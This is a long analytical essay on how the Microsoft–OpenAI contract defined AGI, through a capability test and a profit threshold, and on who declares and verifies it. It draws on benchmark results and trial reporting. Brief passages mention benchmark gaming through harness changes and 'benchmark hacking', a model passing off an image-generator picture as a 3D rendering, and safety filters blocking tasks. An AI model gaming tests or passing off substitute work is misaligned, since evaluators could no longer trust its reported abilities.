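The "humans" in the comparison could be typical workers in each job or the best specialists. OpenAI benefits if the comparison is with typical workers, and Microsoft benefits if it is with specialists. The ordinary meaning is closer to typical workers, because people who are not the best in the world at their jobs do most economically valuable work. The contract should also state whether the humans may use AI. If they may, the threshold rises whenever AI improves, and a system might never outperform a person who is using that same system.

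OpenAI has the stronger argument about "most", which in ordinary English means more than half. Microsoft could reply that the term being defined is *general* intelligence, so the system should do more than half of the work in every major part of the economy. Otherwise, a system could qualify by doing nearly all office work but no nursing or construction.

"Economically valuable" can be read as a filter that excludes unpaid activities such as hobbies and counts every remaining task once, or as a weight that counts each task in proportion to what people earn from it. If OpenAI's system can do many low-paid tasks but not the best-paid ones, counting each task once favours OpenAI and weighting by pay favours Microsoft. If the tasks the system can do were instead the best paid, each company would prefer the other reading.

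The definition's last word, "work", may matter most. Microsoft gains if it includes physical work, such as bricklaying, which a language model cannot do, and OpenAI gains if it means only what people do on computers. The definition contains no such limit, which favours Microsoft. OpenAI could argue that two companies making a deal about software meant work that software can do, but its announcement of the deal listed robotic control among recent advances in AI, which weakens the argument.

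When a contract's wording is this open to interpretation, lawyers look at what the parties expected. The Information reports that people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy in 2019 and that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the provision. This helps Microsoft somewhat, because people who thought AGI was a fantasy presumably had a demanding version of it in mind. But it may only show that nobody at Microsoft gave the wording much thought.

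### The other description of AGI in July 2019

OpenAI described AGI differently when it announced the deal on 22 July 2019. It said an AGI could master a field to "the world-expert level" and master more fields "than any one human", like a tool that combined the skills of Curie, Turing and Bach. The announcement doesn't mention pay, and it calls AGI a tool, whereas the contract requires high autonomy.

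The two tests can give opposite results. Few people reach the top of more than two or three fields, so a system with world-class ability in six sciences might pass the announcement's test even if it could not run a payroll department. A system that did most office jobs slightly better than the people who hold them, but was world-class at none, would fail the announcement's test and might pass the contract's. "Field of study" also excludes manual trades, so the question of physical work hardly arises.

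OpenAI has also used looser descriptions. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work. A signed definition would normally prevail over a press announcement or a web page. But a party can offer such statements as evidence of what an ambiguous definition meant, so a company is safest quoting the contract's definition exactly whenever it describes the deal in public.

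### A worked example: physical work and wages

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an economy has 1,000 kinds of task: 600 computer tasks and 400 physical ones. A new system beats humans at 480 of the computer tasks (80 percent) and none of the physical ones. "Most" means more than half.

If only computer tasks count, the system beats humans at 80 percent of them and passes. If physical tasks count too, it beats humans at 480 of 1,000 tasks, or 48 percent, and fails.

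Now suppose we weight the tasks by wages, and people earn $2 billion a year from each kind of computer task and $1 billion from each kind of physical task. Total wages are $1,600 billion. The 480 tasks account for $960 billion of that, or 60 percent, so the system passes even though physical work counts.

But the computer tasks the system cannot do might be unusually well paid, such as winning clients or taking responsibility for large decisions. If people earn $10 billion from each of those 120 tasks, wages for computer tasks total $2,160 billion. The system's share is still $960 billion, or 44 percent, so it fails even when physical work is left out.

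| Which tasks count | By number of tasks | By wages, if all computer tasks pay the same | By wages, if the 120 tasks it cannot do pay most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer tasks only | 80%, passes | 80%, passes | 44%, fails |
| Computer and physical tasks | 48%, fails | 60%, passes | 38%, fails |

The system has the same abilities in every cell. In 2019 neither company could have known which weighting method would favour it, so that would have been a good time to agree on one. Once a system is near the threshold, each side can work out which method it prefers.

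Another problem with wage weighting is that AI can change the wages. In the case where all computer tasks pay the same and physical work counts, the system passes with 60 percent. If competition from the system then halves pay for the 480 tasks it does well, those tasks are worth $480 billion out of a new total of $1,120 billion, or 43 percent. The system would pass at release but fail later because it had lowered the wages for those tasks. A contract can prevent this by using the wages of a fixed year.

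### What evidence is available in late 2026

Nobody had a broad test of paid work in 2019. There are now several, and their results are very far apart.

OpenAI's own test, GDPval, comes closest to the wording of the definition. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks based on their own work, and expert graders compare a model's output with a professional's. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (spring 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9 percent of the comparisons and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 80.3 percent.

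A company that wanted to declare AGI would probably start with that result, because it covers many occupations, the humans are experienced, and the score is far above half. But "wins or ties" is a weaker standard than "outperforms". If more than about 35 percent of GPT-5.5's comparisons were ties, it won fewer than half. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the tasks as "digital knowledge-work", so GDPval provides no evidence about physical work. For occupations such as concierges and supervisors of detectives, it tests only the parts of the job that a person can do on a computer.

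A job also involves more than the tasks in a benchmark. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval and two similar tests for the research group Epoch AI. They expect AI that does better on these tests to be more useful in practice. But they conclude that high scores would not imply that AI could automate digital professions end to end, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Someone still has to notice that a task needs doing, write the instructions and deal with the consequences.

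Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes a benchmark of larger pieces of work, made up of 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork in areas such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours. Three evaluators decide by majority whether a "reasonable client" would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

The best score when the index came out in October 2025 was 2.5 percent. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent in July 2026. The score rose sixfold in about nine months but is still far below half. Each model had up to 24 hours per project and access to more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent criticised its drafts, so a poor set-up is unlikely to explain the low scores.

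Microsoft could have used this result to argue that AI was far from the threshold, but the result would not have been conclusive. The index draws on 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, and many of its projects are visual or audio work, which current models do poorly. A low score on the index therefore does not show that a model is bad at accounting. The scoring is also all or nothing, so a project that is nearly good enough counts the same as an empty file. On the other hand, Scale Labs left out projects that involve physical labour or direct contact with clients, and including them would probably have lowered the scores.

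GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9 percent of comparisons on GDPval but completed only 6.3 percent of projects on the Remote Labor Index. Both are serious attempts to measure economically valuable work, yet two decision-makers who each saw a different one of these results could reach opposite conclusions.

Tests of newer models have not settled the matter. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. Epoch is one small employer with an unusual line of business, but the test included the strongest public models, and an employee's standard is close to what "highly autonomous" would mean on the demanding reading. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* offers contrary evidence, with a top score of 75.5 percent on long tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting.

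GDPx, a test that the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November, illustrates why the choice of tasks matters. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score, 19.3 percent, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4 percent. They think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP, as GDPval does, because AI will matter far more in some fields than in others. GDPx therefore covers areas such as chip design and biology, and leaves out government and real estate. That makes sense for tracking the best models, but share of GDP is a better guide for a definition that refers to "most economically valuable work". A low score on deliberately difficult tasks is also weak evidence of how a model would perform on ordinary ones. Kan and colleagues also note that safety filters lower some models' scores by blocking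 tasks. A contract would have to state whether a task that a model could do but refuses counts as a failure.

AI's record in mathematics is much stronger. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems. The model also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, down from the previous best of 240, and it improved a bound on large gaps between primes that had barely moved in more than 80 years. These results are strong evidence that AI can outperform humans at one kind of work, and they would matter a lot under the July 2019 description, which is about mastering fields of study. But they do little to show that AI can outperform humans at "most" work, because few people make a living by proving theorems.

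Software is a bigger part of the economy, and results there are mixed. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests technical tasks done through a computer's command line, and 74.1 percent on another coding test, DeepSWE. Neither score is measured against human programmers, so neither shows on its own that the model outperforms them. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. If one system has to do most valuable work, nobody can meet the threshold by combining Astra's mathematics with Fable's programming.

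The public evidence does not show that any released system has met the definition in its ordinary meaning. To find that one has, a decision-maker would have to leave out physical work, treat ties as wins and accept well-specified tasks as a stand-in for jobs. Each choice is defensible, but all of them favour the party that wants AGI declared. Even OpenAI's marketing in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) promises only professional outputs that "match industry standards", while the definition requires a system to outperform people. OpenAI might have a stronger internal model, but a decision-maker would need to test that model before relying on it.

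### Four ways to draft a capability threshold

A drafter who wants to keep a capability threshold can name one test, combine several, list occupations or leave the standard open. OpenAI has moved away from thinking of AGI as a sudden event. In a March 2025 post, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*, it described the first AGI as "just one point" in a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is gradual, any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary, and the drafter's job is to define it clearly.

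A named test with a pass mark is the clearest option. Catastrophe bonds, through which investors take on part of an insurer's disaster risk, show why clarity matters. A 2008 hurricane led to a five-year legal fight over what one bond covered, and Reuters reports that such bonds have since moved towards triggers like the wind speed at a particular place. But an AI company can train its models for the test in its contract, whereas no one can change the wind speed to trigger a bond. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has dismissed self-declared AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

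The details of a test can also decide the result. ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a model copes with unfamiliar environments. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9 percent with OpenAI's own. OpenAI says it changed two settings to match real use better and did not aim the changes at this test. Even if that is true, a clause with a pass mark of 90 percent would take effect with OpenAI's harness but not with the standard one.

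The choice of judge can matter as much. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 percent, nearly three times the score from human evaluators. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a proper rendering of its 3D model. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model and inspect it, which AI judges do not do reliably.

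Testers may also lose access to the system. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI打工大排行* (2026), reported that US export controls interrupted the evaluation of Fable 5 after 218 of the 240 projects. The interim score was 16.1 percent, and it would have been 14.6 percent if the model had failed all the remaining projects. That difference mattered little in the ranking but would matter in a contract with a pass mark of 15 percent. A clause that names a test should therefore specify the version, harness, budget and judges, and provide for an incomplete run or the test being discontinued.

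Using several tests can keep any single one from deciding the outcome, but the drafter has to choose how to combine them. GPT-5.5's scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index average 45.6 percent, so it would fail a threshold that required an average above 50 percent. If the contract included a third test and the model scored a hypothetical 60 percent on it, the average would rise to 50.4 percent and the model would pass. Averaging also mixes different quantities, because GDPval's score is a share of comparisons won or tied and the Remote Labor Index's is a share of projects completed. If the contract instead required a pass on every test, the hardest one would decide the outcome, and a party that wanted to delay a finding of AGI would have a reason to propose a very hard one.

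A list of occupations matches the definition more closely. The parties could agree on 50 jobs and require the system to outperform typical workers in at least 26 of them. But jobs change as AI improves. Once AI drafts the contracts, a lawyer's job becomes advising clients and checking drafts, and the system may never outperform lawyers at that new job. The parties can attach a description of each job as it was when they signed, but after ten years they would be testing the system on work that few people still do. Some jobs also require a licence that the law grants only to people, so for those jobs the test has to be whether the system could do the work if the law allowed it.

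OpenAI and Microsoft chose an open standard, whose one real advantage is that it did not go out of date. If they had named a test in 2019, models might well have passed it years ago without coming close to doing most paid work. The standard's weakness is that the parties can hold completely different views of AGI without noticing until money depends on it. Altman and Nadella were running companies that had signed the same definition, yet Reuters recounts that Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that it had not changed the world much. Nadella has said that the real benchmark would be the world economy growing at 10 percent.

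A drafter can keep most of the flexibility of an open standard and still answer the most foreseeable questions. For example, a system could qualify when "without human help between assignment and delivery, and at lower cost than a person, it can do work that earned people more than half of all US wages for computer-based tasks in 2025, to a standard that a reasonable client would accept". This wording settles whether physical work counts, how to weight tasks, which year's wages to use and whether a tie is enough. Measurement would still be a problem because no existing test covers all computer-based work. Someone would have to estimate the share from samples such as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, which currently give very different results.

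## Defining the threshold by profit

According to press accounts, OpenAI and Microsoft added a financial test to the capability test in their agreement in 2023. A system also had to be able to earn everything that OpenAI owed its investors, about $100 billion, but did not need to have earned it already. When this became public in December 2024, many people wrongly took it to mean that the companies had defined AGI solely as making $100 billion in profit.

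### Where the number came from

Unlike an ordinary company, OpenAI could have finished paying its investors, because their returns were capped. When it announced the caps in 2019, OpenAI wrote that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and employees.

OpenAI's profit caps varied among investors. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, quotes OpenAI's 2019 terms, which limited the first investors to 100 times their money and left later caps to negotiation. Fortune (2023) saw documents for Microsoft's $10 billion investment and reported that Microsoft could make up to $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, or about seven times its money. According to *Who's getting the better deal in Microsoft's $10 billion tie-up with ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023), Microsoft would receive 75 percent of OpenAI's profits until it had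 recovered its $13 billion, and then 49 percent until it had made $92 billion. After that, Microsoft's shares would go to the nonprofit.

The caps explain why Microsoft would want a profit test. Without one, OpenAI's board could have declared AGI and cut Microsoft off from new models while OpenAI still owed it nearly the whole $92 billion. The test meant that OpenAI first needed a system that could earn enough to pay its investors in full. Microsoft had little other protection, since OpenAI had no deadline for paying out anything and, under its April 2023 investor agreement, could spend all its cash flow on research.

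### "Sufficient AGI" as a second condition

The Information first reported the profit threshold in December 2024, using documents that OpenAI had given to investors. In the passage that Willison quotes, AGI would be achieved "only when" OpenAI had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. The words "only when" make this ability a requirement for AGI, but a system could have it and still not qualify.

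The Decoder described the profit threshold as an addition to the test of outperforming humans at most commercially valuable work. Other outlets reported only the profit threshold. A typical example, Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence*, was written without access to the original article. It said the companies had defined AGI as OpenAI generating at least $100 billion in profits, and concluded that the partnership would last "basically forever" because OpenAI had never made a profit.

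According to Steven Levy's fuller account in Wired in July 2025, OpenAI's board would decide whether a system met the OpenAI Charter's definition of AGI. OpenAI would also have to determine that the system had reached "sufficient AGI", meaning it could generate the more than $100 billion in profits owed to Microsoft and the other investors. Microsoft could contest this second determination. Levy's account fits the trial evidence, because *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* quotes only a capability test from the 2019 contract, and the profit test was reportedly added four years later.

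The effect of each condition by itself is less clear. The CMA found that the 2023 agreement excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence. But The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. At the 2026 trial, Elon Musk's lawyer Steven Molo described the 2023 terms as giving Microsoft access to AGI. One guess that would reconcile these accounts is that Microsoft kept its rights to a system that met only the capability test and lost them once OpenAI reached sufficient AGI. If so, the profit condition was the one that mattered to Microsoft.

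### What OpenAI would have had to show

OpenAI needed only evidence that its system could earn the required profit, which means a forecast of paying customers, prices, costs and competition. A company with no profits could therefore meet the threshold. Thurrott's "basically forever" was too strong, though OpenAI would have had to persuade people that a business losing money was about to become one of the most profitable in history.

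OpenAI's own record shows how unreliable such forecasts are. Documents that Fortune saw in January 2023 projected revenue of $1 billion for 2024. By the end of 2024, according to Thurrott, OpenAI was on track for about $4 billion. The two-year projection was too low by a factor of about four, even though OpenAI had every reason to impress investors. A forecast of $100 billion from a new kind of system would be little more than a guess.

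The public accounts also leave open several questions that a contract would have to answer.

One ambiguity is whether the profits are annual or cumulative. The Thurrott article assumes they are annual. The Information's phrase "maximum total profits" suggests a cumulative figure, as do the caps, which limited what an investor could receive over the life of the investment. A system that earned $10 billion a year for ten years would meet a cumulative test but fall far short of an annual one.

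A cumulative profit test needs a time limit. The same system would fail if the contract counted only the first five years. Without a limit, almost any profitable product could pass eventually, since $2 billion a year adds up to $100 billion in 50 years. The drafter should also decide whether to discount later profits, because money received in ten years is worth less than money today. At a discount rate of 10 percent, ten annual profits of $10 billion are worth about $61 billion now.

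It is also unclear whose profits count. OpenAI's profits differ from its investors' receipts because Microsoft was to get only part of each dollar. Under the payment terms Kahn describes, OpenAI would have had to make $17.3 billion for Microsoft to recover its $13 billion. If OpenAI made $100 billion in total, Microsoft would have received about $53.5 billion, a little over half of what it was due.

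The sources differ on Microsoft's cap. Kahn adds the $92 billion to the original $13 billion, for a total of $105 billion. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) gives $92 billion as the overall return. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk that OpenAI needed to make $275 billion to pay all its investors what the 2023 agreement promised them. Local News Matters reports that John Coates, a Harvard law professor testifying for the defence, called Schizer's testimony repeatedly wrong. The disagreement it describes was about whether the nonprofit had got a fair deal, so the total may not have been in dispute.

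| What the threshold could have meant | Profit OpenAI would need to be able to make |
|---|---|
| OpenAI makes the reported amount | About $100 billion |
| Microsoft receives $92 billion in all | About $179 billion |
| Microsoft receives $92 billion on top of its $13 billion | About $205 billion |
| Every investor receives its full return | $275 billion |

The middle two figures are calculated from the 75 and 49 percent shares and exclude the small sums that OpenAI had to repay its first investors beforehand. The Information's "about $100 billion" may be what Microsoft and the earliest investors were to receive, in which case OpenAI would have had to make considerably more.

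The accounts of the threshold do not explain which costs OpenAI had to subtract to calculate profit. A model can earn far more than it costs to run while its owner loses money, if the owner spends more than the surplus on training the next model. OpenAI would have wanted to measure the system's earnings before research spending, and Microsoft would have wanted to measure the whole company's earnings after it.

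### A target that grew by 20 percent a year

Evidence from the Musk trial in May 2026 showed that the amount due to Microsoft was not fixed. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board put the company's target redemption amount at $92 billion. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’* attributes the memo to Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. According to Luciano-Adams, the target would increase with inflation and by a further 20 percent a year from 2025 until Microsoft had received it.

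Under the capped-profit terms, $92 billion was the maximum return on Microsoft's early OpenAI investment, as well as the goal presented in headlines such as Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). Microsoft had no guarantee of reaching it. When Molo remarked that the return was "not bad", Nadella told him to write "'92,' or 'zero' or 'negative!'"

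The reports do not give the formula, but Molo's statement that the increases would more than double the $92 billion in less than four years suggests compound growth. If each increase were 20 percent of the original amount, the target would rise by $18.4 billion a year and take five increases to double. If each were 20 percent of the previous year's total, four would be enough, and the fourth would come three years after the first.

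| Yearly increases so far | Microsoft's target, before inflation | OpenAI profit needed to pay it |
|---|---|---|
| None | $92.0 billion | $179 billion |
| One | $110.4 billion | $216 billion |
| Two | $132.5 billion | $261 billion |
| Three | $159.0 billion | $315 billion |
| Four | $190.8 billion | $380 billion |

The last column assumes that the $92 billion included Microsoft's original investment. Inflation would make every figure after the first row higher. The dates depend on when in 2025 the first increase fell, so the target could have reached $190.8 billion at any time from January to December 2028. It is unclear whether the 20 percent increase applied to the whole target or only to the part that OpenAI had not yet paid, but this would have made no difference until OpenAI began to pay out profits.

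The growth was fast compared with the size of OpenAI's business. The first increase alone added $18.4 billion. With Microsoft receiving 49 percent of profits, OpenAI would have had to make almost $38 billion in profit in a year to cover that increase. Its revenue in 2025 was a little over $20 billion, by GeekWire's figures.

A company whose profits grew faster than 20 percent a year would still catch up eventually. Kahn estimated that OpenAI would need about a decade to pay Microsoft off if it made a profit of $350 million in 2024 and doubled it every year. If the full $92 billion target also rose by 20 percent a year, OpenAI would reach it only two years later, in 2035 instead of 2033, but the target would by then have grown to about $684 billion. Schizer pointed out that the nonprofit would have borne this cost, because it was to receive whatever remained after OpenAI had paid the investors.

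Whether the AGI threshold rose too depends on contract wording that neither company has published. If the contract referred to the profits that investors were entitled to, as The Information's summary suggests, the threshold would have risen with their entitlements. A system that could earn just enough to meet it in 2024 would have fallen well short by 2028. If the contract instead fixed a dollar amount, the threshold would have stayed the same, and OpenAI could have reached sufficient AGI with a system whose profits would no longer be enough to pay Microsoft in full. A drafter who uses a number from another part of a deal should specify whether later changes to that number also apply to the threshold.

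A threshold that takes its number from investors' capped returns also loses that number if the caps are removed. This happened in October 2025, when OpenAI's restructuring replaced the profit-sharing terms with ordinary equity, so at most one of the yearly increases took effect. Microsoft did well out of the exchange. Its new stake had no ceiling and was worth about $135 billion, according to OpenAI, compared with a target of $110.4 billion after one increase. The two companies kept a contractual definition of AGI after the restructuring but did not say publicly whether it still included a profit condition.

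### How the two tests can disagree

OpenAI's finances in late 2026 show how much a profit test can differ from a capability test. In *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, The Next Web reported in November that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. If OpenAI had finished a system during that quarter that could do most paid work better than people, the system would have met the capability test at once, but the quarter's loss would have moved the company further from a threshold based on profits already earned.

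OpenAI could have argued that it met the test the companies reportedly used. If its revenue tripled again in each of the next two years, it would reach $90 billion a quarter, or $360 billion a year. At the 35 percent profit margin that Kahn thought reasonable for a software business, its annual profit would be $126 billion. Microsoft could have replied that OpenAI's costs had so far grown along with its sales and that few companies triple in size three years in a row. The two companies could have argued entirely about markets, without mentioning what the system could do.

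An AI company's systems could also pass a profit test without being able to do most jobs. Kahn noted in 2023 that Apple made about $100 billion a year in net income, which it did mainly by selling phones. An AI company could earn as much from a popular assistant, a large advertising business and customers who find it inconvenient to leave. This is why the capability test in the Microsoft contract mattered. The popular summary of the contract was misleading because it implied that profit alone would make a system AGI.

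Competition can also keep a very capable system from passing a profit test. If three companies release equally good systems in the same year, they will probably cut prices until none of them makes much money, and the gains will go to their customers. A company that had the same system to itself could charge nearly as much as the work is worth. The result of a profit test therefore depends partly on the company's rivals, whose conduct neither party to the contract controls.

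### When a money test makes sense

The best argument for defining AGI by profit is that accountants already know how to measure profit. Companies that buy experimental drugs face a similar problem, since buyer and seller disagree about what the drug is worth. Reuters reports that these companies usually make later payments depend on something nobody can dispute, such as whether the US Food and Drug Administration approves the drug by a certain date. An audited profit figure is nearly as hard to dispute. Parties may still argue about accounting rules, but auditors and courts have long experience with those arguments and none with deciding whether a machine is generally intelligent.

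OpenAI and Microsoft gave up most of this advantage when they chose the ability to generate profits, which nobody can audit. They had a reason, because a test of actual profits would take effect very late. OpenAI might have had to sell AGI for years before it earned enough profit to end Microsoft's rights to it. A drafter therefore has to choose between an early test and a reliable one. A possible compromise is to require a smaller amount of actual profit, such as $20 billion in any four consecutive quarters, from a system that has also passed a capability test.

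A profit threshold also partly protects investors. It would have stopped OpenAI from using a doubtful declaration of AGI to escape its largest obligation. But Microsoft also had income from the deal besides its share of OpenAI's profits. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total. OpenAI's own revenue that quarter was about the same. Much of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI is presumably money that OpenAI spends on Microsoft's cloud. Such spending raises Microsoft's income and lowers OpenAI's profit, so under the old terms Microsoft could have earned more from OpenAI while OpenAI remained below the profit threshold.

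OpenAI could also have influenced its profits, because it set its own prices and research budget and had reserved the right to reinvest everything. Testing what a system *could* earn limits this manipulation, because OpenAI could not fail the test just by spending the money. But OpenAI could still skew the forecast, making it optimistic when it wanted to leave the deal and cautious when it wanted to stay.

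The most serious objection is that the profit condition worked against the purpose of the clause. According to the *Financial Times*, the 2019 carve-out was meant to keep AGI out of commercial use. Under the profit condition, OpenAI would have had to prove that the technology was worth at least $100 billion commercially before withholding it. A system too dangerous to sell might have failed the condition because it could not be sold. OpenAI could have argued that the system was able to earn the money if released, and Microsoft could have argued that a system nobody can safely sell has no such ability.

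### The Windfall Clause

An agreement about advanced AI can set its threshold by profit without mentioning AGI. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies sign a commitment to give away part of any extraordinarily large future profits, with profits measured as a share of world economic output. A company would sign early, while it still thought such profits unlikely and the promise cost it little.

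World output is somewhat more than $100 trillion a year. If it is $110 trillion, a threshold of 0.1 percent is $110 billion in annual profit. This is similar to the number in the Microsoft contract but much more demanding, because the company has to make that profit in one year, while the contract's figure was probably a total over many years. The threshold also changes with world output. The world economy usually grows by around 5 percent a year before adjusting for inflation, which would raise the threshold to about $134 billion after four years. If growth were 20 percent a year, it would reach $228 billion in the same period.

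The payments can start small and rise with profits. Suppose a company owes 1 percent of any profit above 0.1 percent of world output, and a higher rate on profit above 1 percent of world output. With $111 billion in profit it owes $10 million, and with $500 billion it owes $3.9 billion. A company just above the threshold has almost no reason to dispute whether it has crossed it. But under an AGI clause like Microsoft's, all the consequences depend on a single finding, so both sides have a strong reason to dispute it.

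Profit suits the Windfall Clause because O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues wanted to share the gains if a few companies became enormously rich from AI, whether or not that AI was AGI. The clause would not help decide who may use a dangerous system, since a company could build one long before it made large profits. As with a tax on profit, a company could also pay less by spending its surplus on expansion or moving its most valuable business to an affiliate that had not signed, so the contract would have to cover affiliates and define profit in detail.

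OpenAI's profit caps worked similarly, since they could take effect without anyone deciding whether OpenAI had built AGI. Problems began when the companies also used the caps to help decide who could use the technology.

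## Deciding who declares AGI and who checks the declaration

Whether a contract defines AGI by ability or by profit, someone has to decide whether a particular system meets the definition. By 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft had left that decision to OpenAI's nonprofit board and given Microsoft a separate role where profits were concerned. In October 2025 they added a panel of outside experts to check OpenAI's decision.

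### The nonprofit board

In 2023 OpenAI wrote on its website that its nonprofit board would determine when the company had attained AGI. VentureBeat asked two lawyers about this that November. Anthony Casey of the University of Chicago Law School thought it unusual for a board to decide something so technical, but saw no legal obstacle because corporate law already expects directors to oversee whatever is critical to a company's mission. Suzy Fulton, who advises technology start-ups, saw a safeguard in the fact that most of the directors held no shares in OpenAI. But three of the six worked there: Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever.

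Adam D'Angelo was the only one of the original six directors still on the board after Altman's dismissal and return later that month, and Microsoft helped choose the new members. In text messages that GeekWire found among the court filings, Altman asked Nadella and Scott about candidates, and Scott answered one name with "Strong strong no". They were trying to end a crisis over Altman's job, and GeekWire reports no mention of AGI. Still, Microsoft had a say in choosing the directors even though it would lose rights if they declared AGI. A drafter who gives this decision to a board should specify how many directors must be independent of both companies, and should require those directors' votes.

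A board also depends on the company's staff for information. Two of the outside directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified that they had no notice of ChatGPT's release and learned of it from screenshots on social media. Toner added that she was "used to the board not being very informed". Directors could miss a research result in the same way, so the contract should require the company to report certain results to them.

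The contract apparently required the board only to declare AGI in good faith, according to The Algorithmage's *OpenAI's Future with Microsoft Hangs on the Limits of AI Intelligence* (2025), a blog post that seems to reproduce an article from *The Wall Street Journal*. Meeting that standard depends mainly on whether the directors honestly believed what they declared, which makes it much easier to satisfy than a test of whether the system really met the definition.

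The same post reports that OpenAI executives had discussed basing a declaration on a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Programming is a small part of paid work, so directors would have had trouble defending that choice under the definition. But they could have argued that an agent able to write any software could do most other work too, and Microsoft would have had to show that the directors did not believe this.

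Microsoft could contest a declaration only by suing. Its veto over Major Decisions may not have covered one. GeekWire lists changes of structure, payments to partners, mergers and dissolution among those decisions, but does not mention a declaration of AGI. Futurism, summarising the *Journal*'s reporting, says some Microsoft executives thought the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable" and had never wanted it. Microsoft accepted it in 2019 because it was far behind in AI.

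### Microsoft's consent to "sufficient AGI"

Microsoft had more say over whether OpenAI had reached "sufficient AGI", the profit threshold. Microsoft reportedly had to agree before OpenAI's finding took effect, though it could not unreasonably refuse.

Microsoft had the right to sue over a declaration of AGI, but a claim of sufficient AGI required its consent. If Microsoft did not respond, a declaration of AGI stood, while a claim of sufficient AGI remained only a claim. OpenAI would then have had to persuade a court that Microsoft's refusal was unreasonable, and Microsoft would meanwhile have kept any rights that depended on the finding.

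To be reasonable, a refusal by Microsoft had to concern whether a system could earn about $100 billion, so Microsoft could not have refused merely to get a better price on cloud services. But a competent accountant could easily have produced a forecast of $60 billion, and for as long as the forecasts were doubtful, Microsoft's consent right came close to a veto. A drafter can weaken such a veto by treating silence for 30 days as consent and sending any refusal to a neutral accountant.

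Accounts differ on whether Microsoft also took part in the first finding. The technology commentator M.G. Siegler writes that the board could declare AGI "in consultation with Microsoft", but Nolan writes in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (2025) that OpenAI alone could decide. Both may be correct, since OpenAI could have consulted Microsoft and then ignored its advice. Nolan also reports that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration based on one high-performing model, and she counts the expert panel as a win for Microsoft.

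### The expert panel of October 2025

The joint statement of October 2025 contains little about the panel beyond its task of verifying a declaration by OpenAI. The companies have not disclosed who would sit on the panel, who would appoint them or what criteria they would apply. They also have not disclosed the standard of proof, the deadline, the panel's access to OpenAI's models or any right of appeal. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* complained about the missing names and criteria soon after the announcement. Siegler thought the panel was an improvement on a board with a "huge conflict of interest", but doubted experts could settle a definition that nobody else had settled.

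There is no public sign that the companies ever appointed anyone. In their February 2026 statement, they confirmed that the process was unchanged but named no members, and two months later they removed AGI from the contract. They may have planned to choose the experts only after a declaration. That would have saved money, but the two sides would have had to negotiate over the experts when they disagreed most.

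"Verify" could mean that the panel decides for itself whether the system is AGI, or that it only checks whether OpenAI's conclusion was reasonable. The two readings could produce opposite results. If the standard were "more likely than not", an expert who thought there was a 40 percent chance that the system met the definition would reject the declaration under the first reading. Under the second, the same expert could approve it as a view that a reasonable person might hold.

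It is also unclear who could declare AGI on OpenAI's behalf. The joint statement refers to a declaration "by OpenAI", which could mean the nonprofit's board, the for-profit company's board or the chief executive. OpenAI has since edited the page on its structure to remove the sentence about the board determining AGI. The two boards have nearly the same members, so the choice between them might not have changed the vote. But the directors' duties differ, because on the for-profit board they may weigh shareholders' interests in most decisions.

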